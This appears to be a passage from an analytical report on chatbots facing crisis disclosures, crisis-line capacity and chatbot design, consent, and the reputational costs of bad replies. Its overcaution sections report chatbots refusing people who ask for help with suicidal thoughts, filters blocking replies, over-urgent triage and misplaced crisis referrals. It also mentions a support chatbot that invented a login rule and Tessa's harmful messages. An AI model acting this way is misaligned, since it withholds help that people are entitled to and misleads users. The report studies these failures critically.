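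Most deployers could solve this problem more easily than OpenAI or Google can. A British water company, for example, knows that nearly all its customers are in Britain. Its software can send a fixed message containing the right helpline number, so the model never has to generate it, and someone can check the number every month.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* calls showing a crisis line the "gold standard" for a safe response, but points out that little data supports the practice. None of these tests measures whether people call, whether a counsellor answers, or whether the conversation helps them.

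### Refusals and scripts that shut people out

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. Someone who writes that they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice is doing what suicide prevention campaigns urge, but a chatbot may refuse with "I cannot help with requests related to self-harm." Cantor and colleagues give almost exactly this reply as an example of a non-answer. The reply contains nothing dangerous, so a test that rewards refusal would pass it.

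In the 2025 test, Gemini generally refused even low-risk questions, such as those a student or a worried parent might ask. A year later, its app answered 76.7% of all 30 questions directly, more than the average of the five apps. Google seems to have corrected much of this excessive refusal, though answering more questions also gives the newer version more chances to answer one it should not.

Filters can produce the same error by blocking a reply entirely. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter in the service that ran it. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations that showed a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter reacted to agitation and missed the plans, so it left many upset people without a reply and did little about the greatest danger.

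In the triage study, chatbots chose the wrong level of urgency in 786 cases, and in 763 of those (97.1%) the level was too urgent. They were right in only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors reflect unclear boundaries between levels, since pairs of clinicians agreed on the level only 63.1% of the time, but random disagreement would not make nearly all the errors too urgent.

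There is a good argument for referring people to emergency care even when the risk is unclear. Missing an emergency can lead to a death, which is far worse than a miserable night in an emergency department for someone who could have waited. Users also can't talk a chatbot out of a fixed referral. But a referral only helps if people follow it. Some will stop replying, or learn to leave out the word that triggered it, which makes it harder for the chatbot or anyone else to help them.

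John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told CrisisTalk that the usual chatbot reply amounts to "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Someone who already believes they are a burden may hear that as confirmation. A chatbot can give the same crisis line number without ending the conversation if it also acknowledges what the person wrote, asks if they are safe now and offers to stay while they decide whether to call. No published trial seems to have tested whether more people call when a chatbot does this.

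### Does safety training do harm?

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue that training models to be safe can make them bad at therapy. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it lessens. The therapist must not stop the patient partway through to relieve the distress.

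Four models played the therapist in 250 such scenes. They often reassured patients that they were safe and told them to focus on their breathing, which interrupts the treatment. In 274 flagged replies, the models brought up crisis lines or emergency services inappropriately. In 49 others, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated the patient's memory as a present emergency. In one of these, it told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of police at the scene.

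These are real mistakes, but the study does not establish their cause. Showing that safety training caused them would require comparing the same model before and after that training, and the researchers compared only finished models. A model trained on many ordinary conversations and few therapy sessions might make the same mistakes without any safety training.

The results also vary between tests in a way that the argument does not predict. The researchers ran a second test with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a client learns to question an unhelpful thought. Gemini made 139 misplaced crisis referrals in the first test, among the most of any model, but added none in the second, even when the client mentioned thoughts of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 2 in the first test, but in the second it made safety additions in 31.0% of the 29 exercises where the client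 mentioned such thoughts, and in 0.7% of the 146 others. The researchers say that the same ranking of models appears in both tests, but their own figures contradict this.

The study's claim that performance falls sharply when a patient is at imminent risk rests on six scenes. Two tables give different scores for Sonnet's therapeutic appropriateness in those scenes, 0.72 and 0.33. All the judges were language models, and they agreed poorly on this measure. No real patients took part, so the study can show departures from a treatment manual but not harm.

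The second test also counts checking on a client's safety as interference, though most people would want this. The researchers added a sentence about thoughts of self-harm to exercises on everyday subjects such as housework. Sonnet acknowledged the sentence, did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The instructions had told it to give crisis resources only if the danger was imminent, but a careful therapist would probably have checked too. In a front-line chatbot, continuing the exercise without checking would be worse.

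The finding still supports a narrower claim, that the same words can help one person and hinder another, and that which they will do can't be predicted from the person's message alone. An electricity company does not provide exposure therapy, so its chatbot is very unlikely to interrupt a session. The finding matters more to a charity that runs a structured programme, as NEDA did with Tessa, and wants to add a general model with its default safety behaviour.

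### The tested model and the chatbot the public meets

DistressBench and the triage study test models through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. The public uses products that add a system prompt, filters, a role and perhaps a handoff to a person, so results from an API can be a poor guide to how a product responds.

Cantor and colleagues measured the difference by sending every question through both routes, 30,000 times in all. The API versions had no system prompt or added safety layer.

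| Questions | Direct answers in the consumer app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Transluce also compared apps with APIs, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Unlike Cantor and colleagues, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners showing sources of help. Both results may be right. Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers to single questions, which a filter can easily block, while Transluce scored many kinds of behaviour over whole conversations. The models also differed, and for Gemini even Cantor and colleagues found slightly more direct answers in the app than through the API.

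Under either result, a company that rents a model through an API does not automatically get the banners and filters that protect users of the developer's own app. It has to build them or buy them from its vendor, and they may still not work. According to Moen's summary, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

A customer-service set-up changes the model's behaviour in other ways that these tests do not cover. Deployers usually want short answers, and short answers scored worse in DistressBench. An instruction to stay on topic may keep the model from asking the question that would reveal the danger. But a company with staff on duty can transfer the person to a human within minutes, which a model alone cannot do. A model's score therefore does not predict whether the finished chatbot will be safer or more dangerous than the model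 alone.

No published study seems to have sent crisis disclosures to the customer-service chatbots of banks, shops or utilities. The Singapore researchers needed no permission from the companies to test their products, so outsiders could in principle test the chatbot on a bank's website the same way. However, a convincing message might lead staff to search for a customer who does not exist or to send the police to a real address. A deployer can avoid that problem by testing a copy of its own chatbot, with the real system prompt and filters, and warning its staff beforehand.

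## Should a crisis line let a chatbot answer?

A crisis line that is considering a chatbot should compare it with the service people get now. On some lines a trained counsellor picks up within a minute, while on others about half the callers reach nobody.

### How often a counsellor answers

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the national crisis line of the United States. It passes calls, texts and web chats to more than 200 independent centres, day and night. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, follows the service from July 2022, when the number 988 came into use, to September 2025. Monthly contacts rose by about 90% over that period. The last month looked like this:

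| September 2025 | Contacts | Answered by a counsellor | Average wait for an answer | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 460,264 | 90% | 34 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Texts | 119,747 | 95% | 9 minutes 8 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Chats | 92,936 | 77% | 4 minutes 45 seconds | 30 minutes |

About 76,000 contacts ended that month before a counsellor answered. Some of these people had changed their minds or lost the connection, so the line did not fail all of them. But the average waits cover only answered contacts, so they leave out everyone who gave up.

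Answer rates also fell below the averages in some months and states. In June and July 2024, advertising and improvements to the text and chat services brought in far more people than usual. By July the answer rate had dropped to 82% for texts and 70% for chats, and texters were waiting about 12 minutes. In September 2025 the answer rate for calls ranged from about 57% to 100% across states. If a state's centres don't pick up within about two minutes, the system normally sends the call to a national backup centre, so some callers in the states with the lowest rates presumably still reached someone.

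South Korea's suicide-prevention line, 109, has done much worse. In the first quarter of 2026 it received an average of 1,118 calls a day and answered 532, or 48%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. Demand had grown quickly since January 2024, when the government merged several older lines into one easy-to-remember number, and counselling calls rose from 219,650 in 2023 to 352,914 in 2025. Korea Herald's *Korea's suicide fix starts with answering calls* points out that Korean news articles about suicide routinely end by telling readers to ring this number.

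In May 2026 the government announced an increase from 103 counsellors to 200 by October. The existing staff could handle at most 580 calls a day. If the new ones work at the same pace, 200 counsellors could handle about 1,126, just above the 1,118 daily calls in early 2026. But 63.5% of calls come between 4 p.m. and 3 a.m., so the line could still be overloaded in the evening and have counsellors free in the morning. In September the government made 109 an emergency number, which people can ring free even if they haven't paid their phone bill (Money Today's *"You are precious"... Government makes suicide prevention hotline '109' free* (2026)). That may bring in more callers, but some of the 1,118 calls were presumably repeat attempts by people who hadn't got through, and those should become rarer.

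### How good the human service is

The quality of help from counsellors varies a great deal. In the best-known study, researchers silently listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) reported it in two papers, including *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*. Quality differed greatly between centres, and some responses were unacceptable. Counsellors did not consistently assess the risk of suicide, and in about half of the 1,431 crisis calls they asked nothing about suicidal thoughts.

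The helpers who showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with the caller had better results by the end of the call. Active listening, such as repeating back what the caller had said, was not linked to better results on its own. This matters for chatbots because language models are very good at repeating back what someone has said.

The calls are more than twenty years old, and the American network has since adopted standards for assessing risk, so the figures should not be used to describe 988 today. But they do show that counsellors did not always ask the right question, so a chatbot should not be compared with a counsellor who always does.

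Calls to crisis lines seem to help. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which callers were less distressed and less suicidal at the end of a call than at the start, and an evaluation of Lebanon's national line that found a similar drop in distress. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have calmed down anyway. The paper also cites a systematic review which found that none of the questionnaires helplines use to judge suicide risk is accurate enough to rely on alone.

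### Four jobs a chatbot could do

Crisis lines can use AI in very different ways, and the danger depends mostly on whether the model's words reach the caller and whether a counsellor sees them first.

| Job | Does the caller get the model's words? | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Helping counsellors with drafts, notes or training | Only if a counsellor passes them on | A tired counsellor sends a poor draft or files a wrong note |
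| Sorting contacts by urgency | No | Someone in danger waits longer |
| Keeping people company in the queue | Yes, until a counsellor is free | Someone gives up before reaching a counsellor |
| Answering in place of a counsellor | Yes, throughout | Someone gets a dangerous reply and no human notices |

### Helping the counsellors

Writing reports is the least risky job for software on a crisis line, and may also be one of the most useful. Counsellors on Korea's 109 line spend 20 minutes writing a report after each conversation. The Korean government expects software to cut this to 5 minutes from November 2026. At 532 conversations a day, that would free 133 hours of counsellors' time daily, without any caller having to talk to a machine. The figure is a forecast, and counsellors will need some of that time to correct the reports. The software is also meant to find past callers with problems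 such as debt and connect them with local services, so an error in a report could be passed on to those services.

Using a chatbot to train counsellors is similarly low in risk, because an odd answer affects a practice session rather than a real conversation. In 2021 the Trevor Project, a US charity for LGBTQ+ young people, introduced Riley, a teenager simulated by a language model, so that trainees could practise before they talked to anyone in distress.

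Drafting replies gives the model more direct influence over what callers are told. In *CARE* (2026), Astrin, Segal and colleagues built a system that suggests replies to volunteers at Sahar, an Israeli chat service, and the volunteers decide whether to use them. Sahar handles more than 50,000 conversations a year in Hebrew and Arabic. Volunteers often run several conversations at once, and a slow reply can lose someone who is suicidal.

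The researchers further trained Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, on past conversations. For each language, they picked 1,000 conversations that had gone well and used 800 for training and 200 for testing. In the test, the model read the part of a real conversation that came before the counsellor's reply, then wrote its own reply. The researchers compared the two replies for meaning and strategy, such as whether both invited the person to say more. The trained model's replies were closer to the counsellors' than those of models without this training.

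That is a sensible first result, but similarity to a past reply is a weak measure of quality, because a reply better than the counsellor's would lose points for being different. Conversations counted as having gone well if the volunteer who conducted them rated them 4 or 5 out of 5, and volunteers can misjudge their own work. The test also left out the volunteers who would use the system. A volunteer with three conversations open may start sending suggestions without reading them properly, and then the caller is in effect talking to the model.

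### Koko and the question of consent

Koko, a non-profit peer-support service, had tried AI-drafted replies with real users more than three years earlier. On Koko, people post about their troubles and other users write back. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had helped write messages to about 4,000 people. Senders could edit or reject the drafts. According to Morris, recipients rated these messages higher than messages people had written on their own, and response times fell by half.

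Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, and that "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him. He said that the senders had chosen to use the tool, that each message carried a note saying the sender had written it with Koko's bot, and that the disappointment he had described was his own team's.

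Morris's critics answered that seeing a note on a message is not the same as agreeing to take part in an experiment, and that no ethics board had reviewed the experiment. Morris thought the work was exempt from the rules on consent. Even if he was right, a crisis line has more to lose than a technology company if its users feel deceived.

Koko never published the experiment as a full study, so we can't check how the ratings compare. The ratings also measure how a message felt to the reader, which may differ from how safe it was. Still, the two findings are compatible, because people can like a message and then like it less when they learn where it came from. A crisis line could get the first effect without the second only by hiding the chatbot's role, which it should not do.

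Consent also covers what happens to the conversations afterwards. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity ended the arrangement within days. Its users had accepted terms that mentioned data sharing, but few people in crisis read the terms.

Later projects have been more careful with personal data. In the Lebanese study, the recordings never left the helpline, and software removed names and other identifying details from the transcripts before the researchers saw them. Astrin and colleagues also had identifying details removed, and trained their model on a single gaming graphics card. A charity could therefore run such a system itself and keep its conversations away from outside companies.

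### Sorting contacts by urgency

If a crisis line can't answer everyone, it would help to answer the people in most danger first. Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model can identify them from calls to Lebanon's national lifeline. Operators there ask callers a standard series of questions, from whether they wish to be dead to whether they have a plan and intend to act on it. The researchers classified a call as high-risk if the operator had recorded a method, some intent or a plan.

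The researchers trained several models on the transcripts and tested them on 60 calls, of which 18 were high-risk. The best model read English translations of the calls and found 16 of the 18 (88.9%). Its published scores imply that it raised six false alarms among the other 42 calls. With so few calls, the share it finds is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 97%. Training for this specific task made a large difference. One large model built for Arabic found none of the high-risk calls before training and two-thirds of them afterwards.

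If this accuracy figure is right, the model would let a crisis line answer many more of its high-risk contacts. Suppose a line gets 1,000 contacts, 300 of them high-risk, and can answer 450. It would reach about 135 of the 300 if it answered at random, and about 271 if it first answered everyone the model flags.

This would leave the people the model misses worse off. In the same example, 33 people would end up at the back of the queue with people in less danger, and their chance of an answer would fall from 45% to about 13%. They are also likely to be the people who find it hardest to say how bad things are.

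But the study doesn't show that a model could do this while people wait. The model worked from transcripts of whole calls, in which an operator had already spoken to the caller for five to ten minutes and usually asked the questions about suicide, so the answers were in the text. Someone waiting in a queue hasn't given any answers yet. The researchers propose the model as a tool for operators, which suits the evidence better. It could, for instance, alert a supervisor to a call that an operator has marked as low-risk.

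The study also used only 383 of the 987 transcripts and left out every call longer than ten minutes, which may well include the most serious ones. It treated the operators' own assessments as the correct answers, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat the operators' mistakes.

South Korea chose people to check whether callers on hold were in urgent danger, and a team on its 109 line was to start doing this in July 2026. This takes staff, but a person can ask a question and hear how the caller answers.

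### Keeping people company in the queue

While someone waits for a counsellor, a chatbot could ask whether they are safe right now, tell them roughly how long the wait will be, and pass on what they write to the counsellor so that they don't have to start again. Nobody would lose a conversation with a human, as long as they kept their place in the queue.

How useful this is depends on whether people call or text. Callers to 988 wait about half a minute on average, which leaves nothing for a chatbot to do. Texters waited more than nine minutes in September 2025, and someone who has just written that they want to die may find that wait very hard.

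The danger of letting a chatbot answer is that people may leave before they reach a counsellor. People who open a chat with 988 first fill in a short survey, which asks for their postcode and whether they are thinking of suicide. Officials told GAO that shortening this survey was one of the reasons contacts went up. If a few questions on a form can put people off, a long conversation with a machine may do so too. Someone might also tell the chatbot everything, feel a little better and log off before the counsellor arrives. That would be a good result for some people but dangerous for others, and staff would have no way to tell which.

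Korea has again tried using people first, by letting callers who are waiting for 109 choose to go straight to a counsellor at Lifeline, a charity with long experience of suicide prevention. Where a second organisation has counsellors free, this is clearly better than a chatbot.

### Answering in place of a counsellor

Seoul's city government announced in 2024 that it would increase the staff of its counselling line from 12 to 30 by 2026, and it also planned a chatbot (Borneo Bulletin, *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030*). The city has since introduced one called Maeumi (Korea Herald, February 2026). No evaluation of it seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether it helps.

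The city's business agency also backed a generative chatbot that offers young people counselling in several personas, as Park (2026) describes in a presentation on youth mental health in Korea. It is meant for prevention and early support, not for people in acute crisis. Park argues that AI should handle frequent, low-intensity contact and pass people on to a human when they need depth or someone who takes responsibility, but says that in Korea this "bridge is still weak". If the chatbot passed people on to a line that misses half its calls, they would have to wait for help.

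Supporters of chatbots on crisis lines can point to a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot for four weeks or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell considerably more with Therabot than on the waiting list, a difference of over 0.8 standard deviations. Participants rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

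These are strong results for treatment over several weeks, but they tell us little about a crisis line:

- The researchers did not admit people who were actively suicidal, who are the people a crisis line exists for.
- Staff monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. An unanswered crisis contact has no such staff behind it.
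- Participants used Therabot for about six hours in total, and the trial measured their symptoms after four and eight weeks. A crisis line often has one conversation in which to get somebody through the night.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is fair for a crisis line that leaves people unanswered. A trial on such a line would test much the same thing, whether the chatbot is better than nothing.

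### The case for letting it answer

The best argument for a chatbot is that many people now get no answer, and a chatbot can take any number of conversations at once. This applies most clearly to a line like 109, which left nearly 600 calls a day unanswered in early 2026. Improving staffing takes months, and even then the evening peak is hard to cover. Officials in five of the eleven US states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble recruiting and keeping counsellors, because the work is stressful and goes on all night, and the pay is often not competitive.

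Some people also prefer to confide in a machine, as Sophie Rottenberg did, and one reason is fear of being judged. People will use chatbots whatever crisis lines decide. In a survey by South Korea's health ministry, 68.8% of people who had used AI in the past month had used it for emotional purposes, such as company, comfort or counselling (Seoul Shinmun's *퇴사도 이별도 ‘AI 처방전’…6명 중 1명 그 조언 따랐다* (2026)). If a crisis line ran its own chatbot, clinicians could at least read the conversations, and the chatbot could pass people to counsellors.

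A chatbot may not be better than no answer, though. Someone who can't get through may ring again ten minutes later, try another line or wake a friend, and a chatbot that holds their attention could stop them from doing any of this. People's preference for machines also doesn't prove that machines are good for them. Rottenberg could talk to ChatGPT without anybody finding out, and that was part of the danger. People who avoid human help may not contact a crisis line's chatbot anyway, because they already have a chatbot on their phone with no link to a counsellor.

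### The case against

A chatbot usually can't send help. When a caller has already taken an overdose, a counsellor can keep them talking while a colleague calls an ambulance, and 109 is setting up a direct channel to the police and other emergency services. Engineers could connect a chatbot to the same channel. But most alerts about rare events are false, so unless a trained person checked each alert first, as happens with OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the line would send police to the homes of many people who were in no danger. An overloaded crisis line would have to take that person off its phones.

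Loss of trust is harder to measure, because people who decide not to ring don't appear in any statistics. People ring a crisis line because they expect a human, and some will not ring if they hear that they may get a machine. The line can reduce this risk by telling people at the start that they are writing to a chatbot, and by letting them refuse it without losing their place in the queue. Consent given in an acute crisis is always doubtful, but a clear choice between two buttons is much easier to deal with than a page of terms.

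Money is another concern, because a chatbot meant to cover gaps in a human service makes it easier to let those gaps grow. NEDA decided to close its helpline while keeping Tessa running. Human services can also close when no chatbot is involved. In July 2025 the US government ended 988's special service for LGBTQ+ young people because the money had run out, although the service had taken 69,571 contacts in June, its last full month. Congress later restored the funding. A manager who loses funding this way and already has a chatbot will be tempted to send those contacts to it.

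Some places also ban AI therapy by law, which may settle the matter for the lines that operate there.

### When would a chatbot do more good than harm?

This example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows what the disagreement depends on. A crisis line gets 1,000 contacts. Counsellors answer 450 of them and help 30% of those people. A chatbot helps 12% of the people it answers and harms 2%, so its net benefit is 10 for every 100 people.

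| Arrangement | Net benefit from counsellors | Net benefit from the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors answer 450, nobody answers the other 550 | 135 | 0 | 135 |
| Counsellors answer 450, the chatbot answers the other 550 | 135 | 55 | 190 |
| The chatbot answers all 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A chatbot that is much worse than a counsellor can still improve a crisis line if it answers only the contacts that nobody would have answered, but it makes the service worse if it replaces the counsellors.

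Suppose the chatbot also draws away people who would have reached a counsellor, perhaps because it replies at once. Their chance of being helped falls from 30% to a net 10%, so every 100 people drawn away reduce the total by 20. With 100 drawn away, the total is 170. With 275, it is 135, the same as without the chatbot.

This assumes that the counsellors they would have reached sit idle instead. On a line that is always overloaded, those counsellors take the next people in the queue, and the total stays at 190. It could rise if people with milder troubles choose the chatbot and leave the counsellors free for people in more danger. The loss occurs when managers notice the shorter queue and cut staff. If counsellors then answer only 175 contacts instead of 450, the total falls back to 135.

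The answer rate changes the result even more. On a line that answers 90% of contacts, as 988 does for calls, counsellors alone produce 270. A chatbot for the remaining 100 adds only 10, and that gain disappears if the chatbot draws away 50 of the 900 people who would have reached a counsellor and nobody takes their place. A chatbot therefore makes far more sense for the 109 line of early 2026 than for calls to 988. But 109 could also hire more counsellors. If counsellors answered 634 of the 1,000 contacts, they would do as much good as if they answered 450 and a chatbot took the rest, and the Korean plan's target is higher than 634.

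The example also treats one person harmed as cancelling out one person helped. Few people would accept this if "helped" means feeling calmer for an evening and "harmed" means a suicide attempt. With the numbers above, 66 of the 550 people would be better off and 11 worse off, and whoever runs the line would have to be willing to defend the harm to those 11. The chatbot's net benefit is zero if one harm counts as much as six people helped. If a harm counts for more than that, the chatbot does more harm than good, even where people would otherwise get no reply.

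No crisis line has published measured values for the 12% and the 2%. To find them, a line would have to contact people again after they talked to a chatbot and compare them with people who got no answer, which is difficult because many callers are anonymous. Counting the people who leave the queue for the chatbot is much easier, because the line's own software can do it from the first day.

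## How much does a bad answer damage the organisation's reputation?

A chatbot can embarrass an organisation without driving away customers. Screenshots of DPD's swearing chatbot spread widely, but DPD doesn't seem to have reported losing customers over them. Its paying customers are mostly retailers, and people waiting for a parcel rarely choose the courier. Some Cursor subscribers did cancel over a login rule that its chatbot invented, though nobody has published how many.

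Charities could lose donations instead. NEDA has given figures for Tessa's harmful messages but apparently none for lost donations, and a charity's income can fall for many other reasons. Insurance is also becoming harder to rely on. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. The insurers were responding to the risk across all companies rather than to any one organisation's record.

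Without such figures, most of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments, which measure what people say they would do.

### Do customers come back?

After a bad experience with a chatbot, only 27% of the 3,566 customers in a 2026 Gartner survey would use one again. Such answers may not reliably predict behaviour, because far more customers in the same survey said they were willing to use a company's chatbot than had used one. Some of the companies may not have had a chatbot, which would explain part of the gap. The 27% could also be too low, because a customer who needs an answer on a Sunday night may go back to a chatbot after saying they wouldn't.

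In an older survey, Gartner (2023) reported that 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their latest contact, and that 25% of those would use it again. Gartner asked people about a chatbot they had just used, whether it had gone well or badly, so comparing the 25% with the newer figure doesn't show whether customers have become more forgiving.

A company also loses much less when a customer stops using its chatbot than when the customer leaves altogether. If a chatbot saves $0.70 per conversation, as in the forecast the CFPB cited, a customer who insists on staff for the next ten contacts costs the company $7 in lost savings. A customer who leaves may cost it years of profit, but the 27% figure doesn't measure how many customers leave.

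Part of the damage comes from how hard it is to get past the chatbot. According to Gartner (2026), customers who fail several times with an AI before they reach a person are less likely to use it again. Customers who did not want to deal with AI at all most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their mind.

### Companies that went back to human staff

In a survey Gartner (2026) published in April, 31% of heads of customer service had laid off service staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. Two well-known companies had already partly changed course.

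Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The chatbot had handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats in its first month. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He said the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the chatbot while it recruited.

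In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business, and that the jobs were not redundant.

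Klarna complained about general quality, and the bank had misjudged how much work was left for people. Neither company blamed a particular bad answer. A deployer can therefore lose money on a chatbot that never says anything shocking, and a count of scandals would include neither case.

### Do people forgive a machine more than an employee?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm causes a harmful error than when a human does. Their explanation is that people see an algorithm as less able to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and judge the brand somewhat less harshly too.

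A company with a chatbot may not get this leniency. *When Algorithms Fail*, which reports eight experiments, also found that people were less forgiving when the algorithm had human features such as a name, when it used machine learning, and when its task was subjective or involved interaction with the customer. A generative chatbot with a human name that discusses a complaint with a customer meets nearly all of these conditions.

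*When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, later reported the opposite of the main result. They showed 286 business students a chat in which a restaurant failed to book them a table. The restaurant's replies came from an employee, a chatbot with a name and human manner, or a plain chatbot. For some students, the dinner was to celebrate an important anniversary. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would avoid the restaurant.

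| Who failed to book the table | Ordinary dinner | Anniversary dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 5.54 | 5.04 |
| Human-like chatbot | 5.63 | 5.61 |
| Plain chatbot | 5.86 | 6.02 |

For an ordinary dinner, the differences between the chatbot and the employee were too small to be statistically significant. For the anniversary, students were clearly more inclined to avoid the restaurant after a chatbot's failure than after an employee's. Kuanr and colleagues conclude that failures by chatbots do more damage when the service matters more, but the chatbots' scores hardly changed between the two dinners. The gap grew mostly because students were more forgiving of the employee when the dinner was important, and it isn't obvious why they would be.

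The students were also mostly men in their twenties, and they only read about a lost booking. Even the employee's failure scored above 5, so failing to get a table mattered much more than who had failed.

The two sets of experiments put people in different positions. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi studied reactions to a brand whose error had caused harm, so their participants were roughly like people reading about a scandal. Kuanr and colleagues asked people to imagine being the customer, with a problem still to solve. A customer can perhaps persuade an employee to fix a mistake but may see no way to persuade a chatbot. Newspaper readers may therefore be fairly lenient about an error that makes the affected customer leave.

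Kuanr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which customers blamed the company more than the chatbot, because they thought the chatbot had less control over what it did. That seems reasonable, since the company decided to use the chatbot.

### Does a human name make angry customers angrier?

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found in *Blame the Bot* that a bad answer damages the organisation's reputation if the chatbot fails to solve the problem. They began with 461,689 chats from a mobile-phone company in 2016 and 2017. The company's chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Customers who used angry words gave lower ratings the more often they called the chatbot by its name, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger.

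These records can't establish cause, because the conversation itself made some customers angry. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which online participants imagined buying a camera. Some read a version designed to make them angry, with long waits and staff who passed them from one person to another. They then chatted with either the "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a portrait and wrote in the first person. The chatbots otherwise behaved in the same way. These are the results for angry participants whose problem the chatbot left unresolved:

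| Measure | Plain chatbot | "Jamie" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5 stars) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with between 171 and 365 participants. Participants who had not read the version designed to cause anger were, if anything, slightly more satisfied with Jamie. Several results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the pattern across experiments is more convincing than any single row.

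Disappointed expectations seem to be the cause. Before the chat, participants expected more from Jamie than from the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards they rated the two about equally. The disadvantage disappeared when Jamie warned people in advance not to expect too much, and also when the chatbot solved the problem.

This appears to contradict Kuanr and colleagues, who found that a human manner softened the reaction to a failure. The most likely explanation is the customer's mood at the start. Crolic and colleagues found the harm in people who arrived angry, while the restaurant customers had no earlier grievance. This fits a further experiment, in which participants were more satisfied with the human-like chatbot when the story made them sad instead of angry (2.53 stars against 1.90).

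A company could therefore leave the name and portrait off a complaints chatbot and lose little. The choice is harder when customers are bereaved. They may well prefer a chatbot with a human manner, but that manner can lead them to expect help the chatbot can't give. All these chatbots were scripted or much simpler than today's, so the effect may be smaller for a chatbot that solves more problems.

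### What happens to the brand after a bad reply in a crisis?

A missing table or camera is very different from a crisis disclosure. The closest evidence is *Chatbots and Mental Health*, a 2023 paper on companion apps by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues. They studied real conversations on two companion apps, tested how several such apps responded to signs of distress, and ran an experiment on how consumers reacted to bad replies.

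*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) gives figures that appear to come from this research. Of 3,200 real conversations about mental health with an app called Cleverbot, 37% contained crisis messages, a minority too large to ignore. Because that percentage covers only conversations about mental health, it would be a large mistake to apply it to all of the app's conversations, let alone to a bank's. In the test of five apps, more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

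Consumers in the experiment reacted negatively to both unhelpful and risky replies, and De Freitas and colleagues concluded that companies that offer generative AI face a growing risk to their reputations. A front-line chatbot, such as a bank's, is more likely to ignore a customer's disclosure of a crisis than to encourage suicide, and the experiment suggests that people would hold the failure to respond against the bank too.

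But people in an experiment see the bad reply because a researcher shows it to them, whereas outside the laboratory often only the person in crisis sees it. The result is therefore better evidence of what a company risks once a transcript becomes public than of how often that happens. The apps also date from 2023 or earlier, and people may judge a companion app differently from an electricity company.

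### Do companies warn investors about these risks?

Companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If bad answers seriously threatened their business, their filings should include warnings about them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked this for AI incidents of all kinds, including car crashes and faked videos. Of the 9,001 incidents they collected, they could compare 1,901 with a company's filings from both before and after the incident.

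In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that kind of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. That share fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies now usually warn about system failures, a category that includes false or misleading information. They warn less often about people relying too much on AI or using it unsafely. Tesla discloses such risks for its driver-assistance software, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

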